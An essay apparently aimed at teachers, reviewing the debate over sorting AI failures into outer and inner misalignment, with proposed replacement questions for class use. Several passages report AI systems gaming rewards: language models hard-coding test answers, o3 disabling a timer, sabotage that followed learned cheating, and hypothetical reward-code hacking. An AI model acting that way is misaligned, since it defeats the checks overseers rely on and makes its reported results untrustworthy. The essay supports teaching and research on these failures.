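In the test mazes, a useless key earns nothing under $R$ and a point under $R'$. By the quick test from Langosco and colleagues, the same agent taking the same route would be inner misaligned under $R$ and outer misaligned under $R'$. Nobody who wanted open chests would write $R'$, so there is little doubt about the published case. When people provide the rewards, however, there may be no program to check. A reader of Shah's post argued, and Shah agreed, that a reward that never appeared in training has no causal influence on the final model, so classifying the failure by that reward makes little sense.

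One alternative is to judge only the feedback the system received. This removes the difference between $R$ and $R'$, but someone still has to define good feedback.

| What one judges | Verdict on Keys and Chests |
|---|---|
| The whole reward function, if it is $R$ | Inner |
| The whole reward function, if it is $R'$ | Outer |
| Feedback given in training, judged by actions | Inner |
| Feedback given in training, judged by actions and reasons | Outer |

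The last row applies if good feedback should reward a good action only when the agent chose it for the right reason. By this standard the feedback was wrong, because training rewarded the agent for opening chests it reached while looking for keys. Shah's scenario with the scheming programmer AI also changes from inner to outer.

For a maze agent, judging by actions is the sensible choice, and DeepMind's classification table works this way. Judging by reasons becomes more relevant if developers can see some of a model's reasoning and reward it accordingly. One defender of the division, replying to Shah, thought that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful for training that rewards reasoning. The defender also considered training on behaviour alone "almost definitely a terrible plan", and so defended the division mainly for systems they thought nobody should build. Shah thought the division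 could be extended to training that rewards reasoning, but that most real failures would still be too mixed to classify as outer or inner.

### Turner's objection to the plan behind the words

Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more basic objection in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticizes a plan that he sees behind the division, in which designers first capture what they want in an objective, then train an AI on it and get the AI to care only about that objective.

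Turner thinks both halves of this plan are extremely hard and unnecessary. An AI that cares only about an evaluation will look for anything the evaluation scores too highly. He is 95 percent confident that evaluations of real-world tasks will always contain errors that a superintelligent AI could exploit. He would try to train an AI that wants diamonds, rather than one that wants a high estimate of how many diamonds it has made.

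Turner also denies that the reward has to describe the final goal. He compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps to produce the behaviour, even though lifting the paws is not the final goal.

Turner's evidence from people is more contentious. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate his brain's reward system. Turner infers that human values come from failures of inner alignment, so a researcher who insists on preventing such failures rules out the only process known to have produced those values. This assumes that brains and artificial networks learn in similar enough ways for the comparison to count as evidence. Turner accepts that they differ in important ways and treats the comparison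 as fairly weak evidence.

The earlier essay gives a simpler argument. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so training gives no special reason to expect an agent that wants the reward itself. This could be good, since a robot that puts trash away and ignores its own reward button is what its owner wanted. Under a strict reading of the 2019 definition, however, that robot is inner misaligned if it searches for ways to put trash away. Ngo avoids this result by counting only undesirable behaviour as misalignment.

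### What the defenders concede

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, has accepted an important part of the criticism. Turner quotes him describing "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology", which was to assume that developers should look for a training objective that captures what they want and then aim for a model that optimizes it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Turner also quotes, mostly uses the two terms for a two-step plan of this kind. He does not think one can label one part of a system outer alignment and another part inner alignment.

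A looser version of the plan holds up better against Turner's first objection. In an example Turner wrote as a dialogue with Hubinger's position, a person watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it touches a gold coin. The agent could fool the person with a fake video, but an agent that wants gold coins has no reason to. The reward therefore only has to produce the right goal in training, not withstand every possible trick. Hubinger called the dialogue a reasonable representation of his position. In it, his side replies that designers should still worry about tricks in practice, and mentions the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera.

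Another reader agreed with Turner that reward shapes a system only indirectly, but thought this made alignment harder, because designers would have even less control over the result. Turner's essay does not resolve this worry, since it offers no finished method. He accepts that for chess it is fine to reward winning and let training work out the rest. Most of the classic cases also come from games and simulations, so his criticism matters more for plans to build advanced AI than for a lesson on the boat example.

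Turner's critics later gained a new argument from language models, many of which game their tests. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner answers that a model which hard-codes test answers has found an unintended solution to a task. His 2022 essay was about systems that seek the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting their reward function. He had already limited that essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. In 2025 he also withdrew one of its arguments. He had assumed that agents would have no information about reward early in training, but language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek reward.

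A reader replied with the case of a model that was supposed to speed up a computation but overwrote the timer to return zero. In METR's example, o3 disabled part of a timer in much the same way. Tampering with the timer looks closer to reward-seeking than hard-coding answers does, but it doesn't show whether the model's goal was a low number for its own sake or might have been simply to pass the task.

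Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, takes a middle position. In *The alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, he calls the division "an excellent starting point". His imagined system has fixed code that issues rewards and learned components that predict them. It is outer aligned if the code rewards what the designer intended, and inner aligned if the learned predictions match the code. If the system learns that secretly hacking its own reward code would bring a high reward, its predictions become more accurate, which improves inner alignment but makes the system more dangerous. Byrnes also points out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help with both problems, so researchers should not expect a separate solution for each.

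### Ngo's and Leike's alternatives

Ngo prefers to switch between several definitions. One is based on behaviour, much like that of Langosco and colleagues. Another is causal, based on how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have prevented it, but it is inner if the system is so inclined to misbehave that hardly any change in the rewards would help.

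This makes the division between outer and inner failures a matter of degree. A large enough bonus for finishing would have prevented the boat's failure. In the invented training corridor for Keys and Chests, the key collector and the chest opener take exactly the same steps, so no change to the rewards along their route could favor one over the other. A failure's classification may also change as techniques improve. If designers learn to reward what happens inside a network, they could prevent more failures by changing rewards, and those failures would count as outer. Ngo welcomes this because he expects failures to be easier to fix once designers can see them in the feedback.

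For systems that keep learning after deployment, he suggests asking how quickly their goals respond to correction. If ten updates would have changed the goal, the main cause is poor feedback during deployment. If 100,000 updates would not have changed it, the cause is earlier, in either the training rewards or the system's inductive biases. He sees no need for an exact boundary.

In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike uses the term "inner" more narrowly, reserving it for optimizers that a model has learned during training. His example is an agent that learns to solve new tasks without seeing any reward while it works on them, so it must form its own internal estimate of what is rewarded. The agent is inner misaligned if that estimate differs from the desired reward on the test tasks.

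Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines. Each displays two numbers, and its hidden payout equals the first. In training the two numbers always match, so the agent may learn to estimate the payout from the second. In the test, one machine shows 9 and 1, and the other shows 2 and 8. If the agent relies on the second number, it picks the second machine and gets 2 instead of 9. It has chosen well according to its own estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

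Leike thinks developers can reduce such problems to outer ones by training the agent further on the new tasks, if they have a reward they trust there. They also need to notice when the tasks have changed and keep the agent from doing serious harm before the training takes effect. These conditions can be hard to meet because a system may change its own situation faster than anyone updates its reward. The tree-chopping agent created its own shortage of trees this way, although the damage was not too serious for it to learn from the mistake.

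### A circuit, a simulator and a cheating language model

The evolved radio raises the question of whether a circuit can have a goal. Ngo defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of the outcome that is tied to the system's estimates of how good outcomes are. The radio makes no such estimates, so under this definition it is neither aligned nor misaligned. Under the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use, one could say that the radio acted consistently with the goal of producing a steady signal, at least in Layzell's laboratory, but this adds nothing to a description of what the circuit did.

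A teacher can still say that the fitness function did not match Layzell's intended goal, since that claim compares the formula with what Layzell wanted. Asking how much the formula would have to change is less conclusive. The radios' signals were weaker than those of the successful oscillators, so Layzell could have withheld the frequency points from weak signals. That would have excluded the radios, but it might have left too little to select early in the search. A shielded room might have excluded them without any change to the formula.

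Box surfing in hide-and-seek doesn't fit well under either outer or inner misalignment, because the fault was in the simulator and the seekers competently pursued a reasonable reward. If a real robot tried the trick and it didn't work, that would be a failure of capability. Ngo has a third category for tampering with the reward mechanism, but the seekers didn't do that.

What an agent learns depends on the reward, the environment and the learning algorithm, so dividing failures into outer and inner requires deciding where the environment belongs. According to Shah, one reader who replied to him counts both the reward and the training situations as outer. On that view, box surfing and Keys and Chests are both outer failures, although Keys and Chests is the standard example of an inner one. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes that people first state which responsibilities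 belong to the reward function and which to the training process. In the paper's example, people tend to feel that an AI with a narrow job should learn to avoid kidnapping even if the reward doesn't mention it, so they would blame the training process if the AI failed to learn this.

Language models that learn to cheat pose a different problem, because one failure leads to another. In Anthropic's experiment, training rewarded the cheating but not the sabotage that followed. Jose and Stastny's replication helps separate the causes, because the wider misbehaviour did not appear when they patched the tests or when they gave the model permission to cheat.

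Either repair was therefore enough in that experiment, though some attempts to reproduce the benefit of permission have failed. A faulty reward produced the cheating, and the model then generalized badly from what it had learned. Both contributed, so calling one of them the root cause would be arbitrary. Shah makes this criticism of root-cause definitions in general.

### Three replacement tests for teachers

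Shah suggests that researchers stop sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner categories and instead directly discuss factors such as the quality of the feedback and the range of training data. Teachers could take the same approach.

| Case | Was the training feedback wrong? | Did the behaviour appear only in a new situation? | What might repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Yes | No | Different points or a different lagoon |
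| Evolved radio | Yes | No | A different fitness function or a shielded room |
| Box surfing | Only if realistic movement was part of the goal | No | Correct physics |
| Keys and Chests | No, judged by actions | Yes | Mazes with spare keys |
| Sabotage after learning to cheat | Yes, for the cheating | Yes | Sound tests, or permission to cheat |

The first question concerns only training situations, so students don't have to imagine what a reward function would have done in the test. It also helps them choose a fix, since changing the reward only in situations that training never reaches wouldn't change the system. The question is harder to answer when only some of the feedback is bad. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, models learned to hack when only 1 percent of the examples they imitated contained a hack. Nobody has a rule for how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. Students also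 can't answer the question for most commercial models, because their training records are private.

Students can answer the second question by comparing an agent's behaviour in training with its behaviour in the test, even if they don't know the reward. But the answer does not identify the cause, because an agent that simply loses its skills may also fail only in new situations. Answering it also requires a boundary between training and testing, which the tree-chopping agent never had. In reply to a similar objection, Shah suggested choosing a point in time and treating everything before it as training. For the tree-chopping agent, a natural choice is the moment just before it cut down its first whole forest.

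Asking students for a repair makes them explain how the failure came about, and an experiment can show whether they were right. But several repairs may work, as with the radio, and a successful one may not show where the fault was. Leike's remedy uses a trusted reward in new situations, so it combines the standard repairs for outer and inner failures. Whether the failure is labelled outer or inner would then depend on which part of the remedy one considered more important.

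An introductory class should probably start with the first question and use the other two as checks. Dropping "outer" and "inner" entirely would make the literature harder for students to read, because most of it uses the terms. Shah himself considers CoastRunners a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, so the pair can still introduce the terms. Before students move on to harder cases, the teacher should say whether the choice of training situations counts as part of the specification, since the label for Keys and Chests depends on it.
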